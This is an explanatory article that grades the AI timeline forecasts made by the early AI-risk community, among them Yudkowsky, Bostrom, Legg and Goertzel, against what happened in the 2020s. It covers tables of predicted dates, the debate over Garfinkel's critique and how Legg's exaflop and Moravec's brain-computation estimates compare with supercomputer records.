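# How the early AI risk community's timeline forecasts compare with the 2020s

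## Who made the forecasts and what grading them requires

An AI timeline forecast gives a year, or a range of years, for some advance in artificial intelligence. Between about 1996 and 2012, a small circle of programmers, philosophers and computer scientists published a number of forecasts about machines that would match or far exceed human thinking. They were also among the first to argue at length that such machines could be dangerous. Some of the years they named have passed, several fall in the 2020s, and others are still ahead, so some of the forecasts can now be checked.

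For a long time, people who forecast advanced AI in the 2020s were considered eccentric. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had encountered the view that AI was repeatedly over-hyped and that new forecasts should be discounted for this. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 the superforecasters in one tournament (people with strong records at predicting world events) gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then advanced faster in 2022 and 2023 than most experts expected. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews reconsidered his earlier judgement that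 people who staked their careers on AI were making "a pretty bad bet". He changed his mind about whether the technology would matter, though, and someone can be right about that but badly wrong about the dates.

### The people

"Early AI risk community" is a loose label for the people around the Singularity Institute, the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the discussion site LessWrong in its first years. These groups overlapped a good deal.

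Critics quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's dates more than anyone else's. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was seventeen. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, with the stated purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In these forecasts, "Singularity" means the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that the forecasters expected to follow.

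At that stage Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come quickly. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he named nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and AI as the way to get past that danger. He planned to get there through a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses its makers. According to the Timelines account, he did not conclude that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality until some time between 2000 and 2003. His earliest dates therefore come from a period when he was eager for the Singularity, and it is often hard to separate what he expected from what he hoped to bring about.

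The Institute held yearly conferences, the Singularity Summits, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, using his posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson had begun in 2006. In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and turned towards mathematical research, so that date is a convenient end to the period.

Nick Bostrom was a philosopher who went on to lead the Future of Humanity Institute. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He thanks Hanson, among others, for comments, so the circle was already forming. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and later co-founded DeepMind. He reviewed his predictions every year on his blog, which few of the others did.

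Ben Goertzel was trying to build the kind of AI he made forecasts about. He ran an AI company called Novamente and was the Singularity Institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At the 2009 Singularity Summit he said he had seven years left, according to The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the event. Carl Shulman is relevant here mostly because he questioned other people's confidence. He was taking part in the community's experiments by 2005, and in 2009 he asked in the comments under Legg's forecast how Legg could be so sure.

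Three older or better-known writers outside this circle supplied much of its material. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, whose function engineers knew how to reproduce on a computer, and scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom took his lower hardware figure directly from that calculation. In a separate chronology of AI forecasts, Timelines lists 2010 as the date Moravec gave in 1988.

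Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, brought the idea of the Singularity to a wide readership with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought it "probably foolish" to expect a machine equal to a human before the hardware matched a brain, which made hardware trends the natural basis for a forecast. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, extrapolated the same trends in popular books. Leaving these forecasters out would give the community credit or blame for reasoning it had borrowed. It would also remove the most useful comparison, since Vinge and Kurzweil used similar hardware trends but predicted different years.

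### The terms

A point forecast is a single date with no probability attached. For about ten years, Legg's point forecast for roughly human-level AI was 2025. Such a forecast is easy to mark right or wrong, but readers couldn't tell from the year alone whether Legg thought 2027 was almost as likely or out of the question.

He fixed this in December 2009. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, replaced the single year with a distribution, which spreads probability over many possible years. Three different summaries of a distribution can pass for "the" forecast. Take a forecaster who gives 40% to 2025, 30% to 2030 and 30% to 2050:

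- The mode, or single likeliest year, is 2025.
- The median, where the odds of "already happened" pass even, is 2030.
- The mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2034.

A newspaper could accurately report any of the three. Legg's mode was about 2025, and his mean was 2028 because the probability he placed between 2030 and 2040 pulled the average later. He added that he had not become more pessimistic over the year but had only written down his beliefs more systematically.

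Legg also put a 90% probability on the event happening between 2018 and 2036. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about ninety of every hundred claims given 90% come true. One claim cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Checking that requires something like the long list in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which gives a separate year for each of dozens of tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. The early community left nothing comparable for human-level AI, where each person was forecasting one event.

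Shulman also asked whether other people with similar knowledge would estimate similar years, and he pointed to Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI had roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman seems right that disagreement among informed people is a reason to widen an interval, though it doesn't show whose estimate is more accurate.

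Resolution is the decision that a forecast event has or has not happened, under a stated criterion. The tournament question about Bostrom has an unusually clear criterion, because it depends only on whether he affirms that human-level AI exists, not on whether he is right. Few of the early forecasts came with any criterion. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that this problem is common well beyond AI, as people often state forecasts of ten years or more too loosely for anyone to judge. Alongside his date, Legg predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had happened when it did, and people do now dispute whether it has arrived.

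### Different events, different dates

"Human-level AI by 2025" and "superintelligence by 2033" are claims about different events. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly what a person can across cognitive tasks. Most later writers call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in almost every area, from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with others. A machine that did the work of a competent accountant, programmer and translator could count as human-level AI and still fall far short of superintelligence.

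Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2040. Legg's old point forecast would then be two years early, his distribution would look good, and the 2033 date for superintelligence would be missed. If superintelligence instead followed within a year, the 2033 date would be met with years to spare, and Legg's grade would stay the same.

Bostrom's paper makes several linked forecasts, and a grader could find the first right and the last wrong. It predicts that the fastest supercomputers would match a brain between 2004 and 2024, depending on how much computing power a brain needs and how quickly computers improve. Leading AI laboratories would have such machines up to ten years after that. Neuroscience might reveal enough about the brain's learning rules by about 2012, a date Bostrom called "a wild guess". Superintelligence would follow human-level AI fairly soon, since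 AIs would help to build better AIs, and faster chips alone would speed up existing AIs.

Kurzweil places his two events further apart. He has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and he puts the Singularity at 2045, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts. Legg now divides human-level AI itself into two stages. A "minimal AGI" would handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and a "full AGI", which would follow three to six years later, would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level", seems closer to the minimal version, but he had not yet made that distinction.

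### The forecasts

Some dates that people quote as predictions were not meant as predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala separate timeline predictions from other statements, such as plans for building an AI and general claims about the field. They worked from a database of AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had helped assemble at the Singularity Institute. In *The Plan to Singularity*, for example, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable, and wrote in the same sentence that this was "not the most likely date". The target was a deadline for beating nanotechnology. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010".

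A year later, in the mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) defended 2008 as the date he expected the Singularity, with a range running up to 2020. Because he stated this as an expectation, it can fairly be graded.

In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance. Goertzel's ten-year forecast was conditional on people really trying, so if it fails he can always answer that they did not.

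Researchers also ran surveys from 2009 onwards. Seth Baum and colleagues asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence when a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives the results. Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled the same conference series in 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute ran one survey that year and another, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in 2012 and 2013.

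Individual forecasts come first below, roughly by the year stated, and the surveys follow:

| Who | Year stated | Event | Date or range | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI, as Timelines lists it | 2010 | Point |
| Vinge | 1993 | Singularity | 2005 to 2030 | Interval, no stated probability |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Point |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Supercomputer matching a human brain | 2004 to 2024 | Interval, no stated probability |
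| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Case for a date; under 50% in 2008 |
| Yudkowsky | Before 2001 | Computing power matching a human brain | 2025 | Point |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Singularity through a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Singularity | 2008, range up to 2020 | Point with an upper limit |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | About 2045 | Point |
| Kurzweil | Repeatedly | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Point |
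| Kurzweil | 2006 | AI able to pass the Turing test | Within 25 years, so by 2031 | Point |
| Goertzel | 2006 | "Positive Singularity" | 2016, if people really tried | Conditional point |
| Legg | About 1999 to 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 | Point |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% region 2018 to 2036 | Distribution |
| Legg | 2009 | Supercomputer at 10^18 operations a second | 2020 | Point |
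| Legg | 2011 | "Proto-AGI" with basic, learned vision, movement and language | By the end of 2019 | Point |
| AGI-09 attendees | 2009 | AI passes the Turing test | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | Survey medians |
| Future of Humanity Institute survey | 2011 | Human-level AI | 50% by 2050 | Survey median |
| AGI-11 attendees | 2011 | Human-level AI | Before 2030, for nearly half of them | Share of respondents |
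| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012 to 2013 | Human-level AI | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 | Survey probabilities |

Two of Kurzweil's entries come from secondary accounts. The 2045 date comes from a summary of his book by AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, and the Turing-test date comes from notes on his talk by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. Yudkowsky's 2021 date also comes from AI Impacts, which describes it as a hardware extrapolation combined with a simple model of machines improving their own hardware. His 2025 figure for computing power comes from a passing remark in a second message of January 2001, by which time he had dropped the estimate.

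Vinge's row uses the interval from 2005 to 2030, which is the fairer version of his forecast to grade because he chose to repeat it seventeen years after his 1993 essay. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) restated the forecast, saying he would be surprised by anything before 2005 or after 2030, and told friends who asked whether the world was on schedule that he still held to it. The same AI Impacts list describes the 1993 essay as arguing for less than thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

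## Forecasts whose dates have passed

Hans Moravec's forecast is the oldest of these. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected machines with human-level intelligence in about 2010, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky published in December 2021. No such machines existed in 2010. Moravec had projected the growth of processing power forward until it matched his estimate for the brain. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted in an index page called *Moore’s Law*, says he got the processing power "almost exactly right" but was wrong to assume that AI would arrive along with the hardware.

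Neither writer mentions a condition on Moravec's forecast, so it counts as an unconditional prediction that failed. Both were paraphrasing him, though, while arguing about whether his method can work at all. If he meant only that powerful enough computers would exist by 2010, his forecast deserves more credit than it usually gets.

Yudkowsky's dates need more sorting because he published expectations, deadlines and wishes within a few years of each other. The clearest wish is *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a mailing-list message from October 1999. It describes a "hoped-for timeline" in which a Singularity Institute that did not yet exist starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power from around the world. The program begins rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and the Singularity is over by two in the afternoon. This timeline should not count as a forecast,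 but by January 2001 he was defending 2008 as the year he actually expected.

### The target in "The Plan to Singularity"

When Yudkowsky announced the Plan on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target for a Singularity, "Assuming we get started soon". The Singularity Institute opened that July, which met the condition, but the founders did not follow the Plan for long. Yudkowsky had wanted to release the core design as open-source software, and he expected an AI industry to grow up around it and do much of the work. After founding the Institute, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete and that a private team would now build the seed AI in three stages. Neither scheme produced a Singularity by 2010, but because the original was dropped, we can't tell from the missed target whether it would have worked.

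The conditions about money are harder to assess. Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start the work and that $300,000 would fund it for three years with two programmers. He thought that even a couple of dozen staff might not be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010, but that they could probably finish "given unlimited time", which no missed date could disprove.

By 2001, Yudkowsky had greatly raised his estimate of what an early Singularity would cost. In that year's version of "Staring into the Singularity", he said that he did not "project" a date but had a target of 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so the claim can't be marked wrong. There is good reason to doubt it, because AI laboratories with far bigger budgets have since needed much longer than four years to get as far as they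 have. But they were not using his design, so their experience does not settle the matter.

The Plan's real predictions are in an appendix, where Yudkowsky dated a series of technologies in "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". Each date was his best guess at when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies on the list came first. He used the dates to work out deadlines. He dated nanotechnology to 2010 and AI to 2020, so AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up. He based his target of 2005 to 2010 on that gap.

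The Plan's forecast for AI was therefore 2020, and the famous 2010 is really the nanotechnology date carried over. Yudkowsky later quoted a remark of his from 1999 that fits this reading, in which he called 2020 the "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI that surpasses its makers. The appendix gives these dates:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) | Missed |
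| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | Missed |
| AI, meaning "the full Singularity" | 2020 | Missed |
| Devices that join brain and computer to raise intelligence | 2020 | Missed |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 | Still ahead |
| Uploading, or copying a mind into a computer | 2040 | Still ahead |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 | Still ahead |

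All four forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. These forecasts were also conditional, but their conditions largely held. Each assumed that the other technologies had not yet arrived, and none had. They also assumed, more loosely, that research would continue at its current pace. A possible slowdown in some of these fields seems a weak excuse for the errors, because judging whether the current pace will last is a large part of forecasting any technology.

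### Nanotechnology by 2010

Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea, gave 2015 as his date for it in a 1995 magazine article. Yudkowsky adjusted expert guesses like this one for what had happened since, and estimated a 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and announcements of large investments.

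*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay, last revised in 1999, in which Yudkowsky recalled a graph of the smallest pieces of material that engineers could manipulate. The line reached single atoms in about 2035. He set the graph aside because it dated from before researchers had used a new kind of microscope to arrange individual atoms. He noted that Drexler was by then saying 2013, but guessed an even earlier date himself.

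No such machine exists in 2026, and the nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 did not happen. He said that such a war would end the world if nobody intervened, but he cannot claim that his efforts averted it, because the technology never came.

The nanotechnology forecast is the most damaging of his early forecasts because he put numbers on it. His 95% interval ran from 2002 to 2020, which left at most a 5% chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020, as any arrival before 2002 also fell within that 5%. One miss doesn't prove much about his forecasting in general, but it matters for the AI dates because his 2010 deadline rested on the nanotechnology forecast. The two errors are therefore partly the same mistake.

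### The range from 2005 to 2020

In 2001 the Singularity Institute published a "best guess" that its final-stage AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. A year or so before, The Plan had forecast AI for 2020. Yudkowsky's central date was now at least ten years earlier, which made the forecast less accurate. He explained his reasons for the change in January 2001.

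He later said that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015. He had widened it to 2005 to 2020, at which point the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside the range.

Widening a range like this is sensible if the original guess is roughly right but too precise, and helps much less if the guess is badly off. Yudkowsky added three years at the early end and five at the late end, which lengthened the range from about seven years to fifteen but moved its midpoint by only one year. The whole range had expired by the end of 2020, when no AI had surpassed people in all areas and none was redesigning itself in the way the Institute had in mind. The interval Vinge gave in 1993 runs to 2030 and is still open.

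Yudkowsky seems to accept the general point. In the 2021 dialogue he mocked forecasters who protect themselves with wide distributions "centered on the same medians produced by the same basically bad thought processes". He preferred his younger self's plain mistake because he had at least been able to notice it.

How bad this miss is depends on how confident Yudkowsky was. "Not very likely" to fall outside the range could mean a 10% chance or a 30% chance. One commenter who defended him in 2022 thought the range sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. A 70% interval should miss about three times in ten, so on that reading this miss is not very surprising.

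The Institute also called its estimate "only a guess" and "heavily contingent on funding levels". It named no sum, so a defender could always blame a lack of money. It still seems fair to treat the estimate as a prediction with a caveat, and as a failed one, because a best guess about when something will happen should account for whether anyone will fund it. The Institute's founders knew how little money they had in 2001 and still named 2008 or 2010.

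Yudkowsky's short timeline was not unusual. In about 1998 Mishka Bukatin, who keeps the web page *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, made a "gut-feeling estimate" that technology would reach the level needed for a Singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. He had noticed that people tend to postpone their predicted dates as they approach, so in December 2010 he deliberately kept his. In May 2020 he added a note that the Singularity had obviously not happened and that AI still could not do the work of software engineers or researchers.

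Bukatin judged himself more harshly than he needed to. He had forecast only that the necessary technology would exist, and in 2010 he believed that computers were already powerful enough. Someone could still argue that he was right and that programmers failed to write the right program in time. A claim that something will become possible by a certain year is very hard to refute, because something can be possible without anyone having done it.

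### The 2021 date

Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists "Singularity by 2021" among his clear early errors, and AI Impacts traces the date to his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", though this origin is uncertain. Yudkowsky's announcement of the essay, *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), told readers to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible" but did not mention a year. Papworth (2005) copied the wording associated with 2021 from Yudkowsky's website into a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky had revised the essay by then, so the copy doesn't show what he wrote in 1996.

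The passage is a short calculation. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs as capable as people are doing the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time, and they think faster after each doubling. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the next takes one, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

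Yudkowsky extrapolated from then-current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and wrote that "the numbers match in: 2021".

It is unclear which event this dates. The quantities that "match" appear to be computer speed and brain speed, which would mean that machines reach human equivalence in 2021 and the Singularity follows four years later, in 2025. AI Impacts and Longterm Wiki both take 2021 to be the year of the Singularity. The forecast fails on either reading, since both years passed without the runaway doubling he described.

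Still, the date is a weak example of a failed prediction. Yudkowsky derived it from a simple model and immediately added that he would "like to do it sooner". By 2001 he had also stated in the essay that he did not project dates. The 2001 range, which he and his colleagues presented as their best guess, is better evidence of what he expected.

### Goertzel's ten years

In 2006, Ben Goertzel forecast a "positive Singularity" within ten years if people really tried. It had not happened by 2016, but he did not specify who had to try or how much effort would count, so nobody can judge the 2006 version on its own.

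His remark in 2009 that he had seven years left makes the forecast easier to grade. If he had thought that nobody was really trying yet, he should still have had all ten years left. Instead he counted the ten years from 2006, which again gives 2016. He may have been joking or encouraging his audience, but taken literally, the remark is close to an unconditional forecast, and it was wrong.

Goertzel had an obvious reason to choose a short period, since the head of an AI company can recruit much more easily for a ten-year project than for a forty-year one. Yudkowsky was in a similar position when he wrote the Plan, which was partly an appeal for money and volunteers. This doesn't make either of them insincere, but they were using their dates to attract support as well as to forecast, and a date that attracts support can be a poor estimate.

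### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and some readers were frightened mainly because he believed it. That year Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, cited Yudkowsky's failed forecasts to argue that these readers should give his estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and showed a tendency to state dramatic views with too much confidence.

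Only two of Garfinkel's six examples concern dates that have passed. The first is the nanotechnology forecast, which he considered especially relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current view. In both cases, Yudkowsky thought an emerging technology was about to destroy humanity, and few other people were nearly as sure. The second is the Institute's expectation that it would build a superhuman AI by about 2010.

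Garfinkel was interested in both the date and the confidence behind it. In 2001 the Institute was also promoting Flare, a new programming language whose developers expected to solve problems with it that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In 2005 Yudkowsky still thought a very small team of brilliant people might be able to build the AI using his latest theory. Garfinkel suspected that the technical work had not held up well, although he admitted he had only skimmed some of it and not properly read the rest.

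His other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team working in a basement until it found a few deep insights and wrote a program that could rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data. Garfinkel judged that progress since then, which has used enormous amounts of both, fits Hanson's side better. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's position was still roughly right, and that he too expected sudden progress concentrated in one place. Examples like this can't settle whether Yudkowsky was overconfident, because the two sides disagree about whether he was wrong.

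The first objection to the critique came from a commenter who said its examples were cherry-picked. Garfinkel had used that word himself and had said that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. The commenter also said he could write an even more damaging list about any other central figure in the effective altruism movement, to which many of the readers belonged. If so, readers would learn little about Yudkowsky in particular from Garfinkel's list.

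The objection is strong against a claim about Yudkowsky's judgement in general, but weaker against one about his early dates. The appendix to the Plan contains a set of dates that he chose himself, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and every one that has passed was too early. Moravec, Goertzel and Bukatin were also too early, which makes the error look less like a personal failing but doesn't make his dates more accurate.

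Others objected that Yudkowsky had disowned this work long ago. On his website, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elsewhere on the site, he called everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Both cutoffs cover all of his expired forecasts discussed here. He was about twenty when he made most of them, and one defender compared bringing them up to criticising someone for a high-school essay.

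Garfinkel rejected the comparison, pointing out that very few people in their late teens or early twenties conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. Another commenter said that disavowing an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from a person's record. Both points seem right. The disavowal could change how much the forecaster's old mistakes tell us about his later predictions, depending on whether he worked out what had gone wrong.

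Garfinkel said he could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from his early timelines. Yudkowsky's best-known writing about his early mistakes covers why he took so long to see that a superintelligence might be dangerous, not his timelines. In reply, the defender pointed to a 2021 passage in which Yudkowsky calls his younger self "plainly and simply wrong". In the same passage, Yudkowsky adds that it would be unfair to expect probability distributions from someone in 1999, when almost nobody in his circle used them.

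That excuse does not fit the Plan very well. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and he gave a probability curve for nanotechnology. He already had the tool he later said was missing, but his curve was centered on the wrong dates and was too narrow.

In another defence of Yudkowsky, one critic of the post argued that anyone who breaks new ground must expect a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but advised readers to correct for that and still take the general direction of his thinking very seriously, because finding the right questions is harder and rarer than assigning accurate probabilities to the answers.

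Garfinkel answered that someone can be unusually innovative without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. He also suggested that being early may itself be a warning sign, since one way to reach a conclusion before everyone else is to be too confident on thin evidence. Separating innovation from estimation seems right when grading dates, because Yudkowsky can deserve a great deal of credit for taking advanced AI seriously in 1996 without deserving any for saying that it would arrive in 2008.

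After the discussion, Garfinkel published a list of things he would change. He conceded that he had not really defended his conclusion about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, and that he could have presented the post as "some evidence" about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining that he had used the first examples that came to mind, having read through old papers and mailing lists some years earlier. He would have qualified or dropped one of the disputed examples, about a mathematical argument for AI risk, and rewritten his discussion of sudden progress. He withdrew nothing about nanotechnology or the Institute's AI, and still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

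## Forecasts of computing power and partial abilities

Even critics of Moravec's 2010 date concede that he forecast processing power well. He, Bostrom and Legg all made separate predictions about hardware, and Legg also made some about particular abilities. Anyone can check the hardware predictions against measurements without agreeing on what counts as human-level AI. Checking the ability predictions takes more judgement, but they are much narrower than predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

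### Legg's exaflop forecast

In December 2009 Legg plotted the speeds of the world's fastest computers over the previous fifty years. He used their scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The scores are given in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A petaflop machine performs 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop machine performs 10^18.

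People had told Legg in 1990, and again in 2000, that this growth could not last another decade. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he again disagreed, predicting about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit from 2020 onwards". He put the first exaflop machine at 2019 on his graph because IBM was discussing how to build one and supercomputing websites treated the goal as achievable.

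The TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers by LINPACK score since 1993. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, topped the list in TOP500's *November 2020* (2020) with 442 petaflops, a little under half of what Legg had forecast. TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) announced on 30 May 2022 that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had become the first listed machine to pass an exaflop, with 1.102 exaflops. Legg's forecast was therefore about seventeen months too early if "by 2020" includes the whole of that year.

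This is a small error for an eleven-year forecast. The fastest machine in November 2009 was Jaguar, also at Oak Ridge, at about 1.76 petaflops. Reaching an exaflop from there takes just over nine doublings, and the top speed had doubled eight times by November 2020.

Legg may have been closer than the list suggests. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that China, by many accounts, already had two exascale machines, one of which had been running for more than a year, but had submitted neither to the list. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* noted some doubt about whether they reached exascale speed in 64-bit calculations. If they did, the delay was shorter, though perhaps not zero.

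A more generous grader could also use a different benchmark. TOP500 publishes a second test, HPL-MxP (originally HPL-AI), which also solves linear equations but does much of the work in less precise arithmetic, as AI programs do. TOP500's *HPCG* (2020) lists Fugaku at 2.0 exaflops on this test, while RIKEN (2020), the institute that runs Fugaku, gives 1.4 exaflops for June 2020. Legg's graph showed LINPACK scores, so his forecast narrowly missed by that measure. But he was interested in computing power because of AI, and for that purpose an exaflop machine did exist in 2020.

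| List | Machine | LINPACK (exaflops) | Mixed precision (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 0.442 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 | Frontier | 1.102 | 7.94 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 |

The Frontier figures come from TOP500's *ORNL’s Exaflop Machine Frontier Keeps Top Spot* (2022). LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranked first in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) but fourth in mixed precision. It still led the LINPACK ranking in November, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

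Legg's second forecast, 10^20 before 2030, looks much less likely to come true. LineShine is about 45 times too slow, and closing that gap by the end of 2029 would require the record to double roughly every seven months. Between November 2020 and November 2026 it took about 31 months to double. At that pace the fastest machine would reach 10^20 in about 2041. Legg had allowed for a slight slowdown, but the actual one has been severe. TOP500 was already describing a "flattening performance growth curve" in 2020, and its November 2026 list contained only 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

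The choice of arithmetic matters even more for this forecast. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, so a hundred thousand of them have a combined peak of about 10^20. Companies have been building clusters of that size since 2024. These figures are theoretical peaks rather than benchmark scores, and most of the clusters never appear on the list. The Next Platform (2025) notes that many large machines don't submit results. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) also thought that LineShine's first place might reveal little about China's standing in AI. Legg's LINPACK forecast for 2030 will probably fail, even though AI developers have already assembled about as much computing power as he forecast, if it is measured at low precision.

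### Moravec's hundred million MIPS

Legg forecast only how fast computers would become. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also estimated how fast they needed to be. His unit was the MIPS, a million instructions per second, and his argument has three steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
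2. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
3. Matching the whole brain therefore takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked this against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

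The paper appeared with comments from other researchers. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised piece of tissue, could represent the rest of the brain. His own rough estimate, based on the number of connections between columns of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also thought that Moravec's estimate was too low if one compared numbers of neurons rather than volumes. This seems to be a mistake, because his counts give the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, and he accepted that his figure could be too high or too low.

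Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 100 million MIPS within about ten years, but thought their owners would never waste them on imitating a person. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He predicted that home computers would have this much power before 2030, and wrote in his abstract that it would be available "in cheap machines in the 2020s".

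Moravec's date left some room for growth in computing power to slow. By his account, individual AI programs ran on about 500 MIPS in 1998, and that power was doubling every year. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between seventeen and eighteen doublings. Computing power would reach that level in about 2016 if it doubled every year, and in 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in 2033, too late for his forecast.

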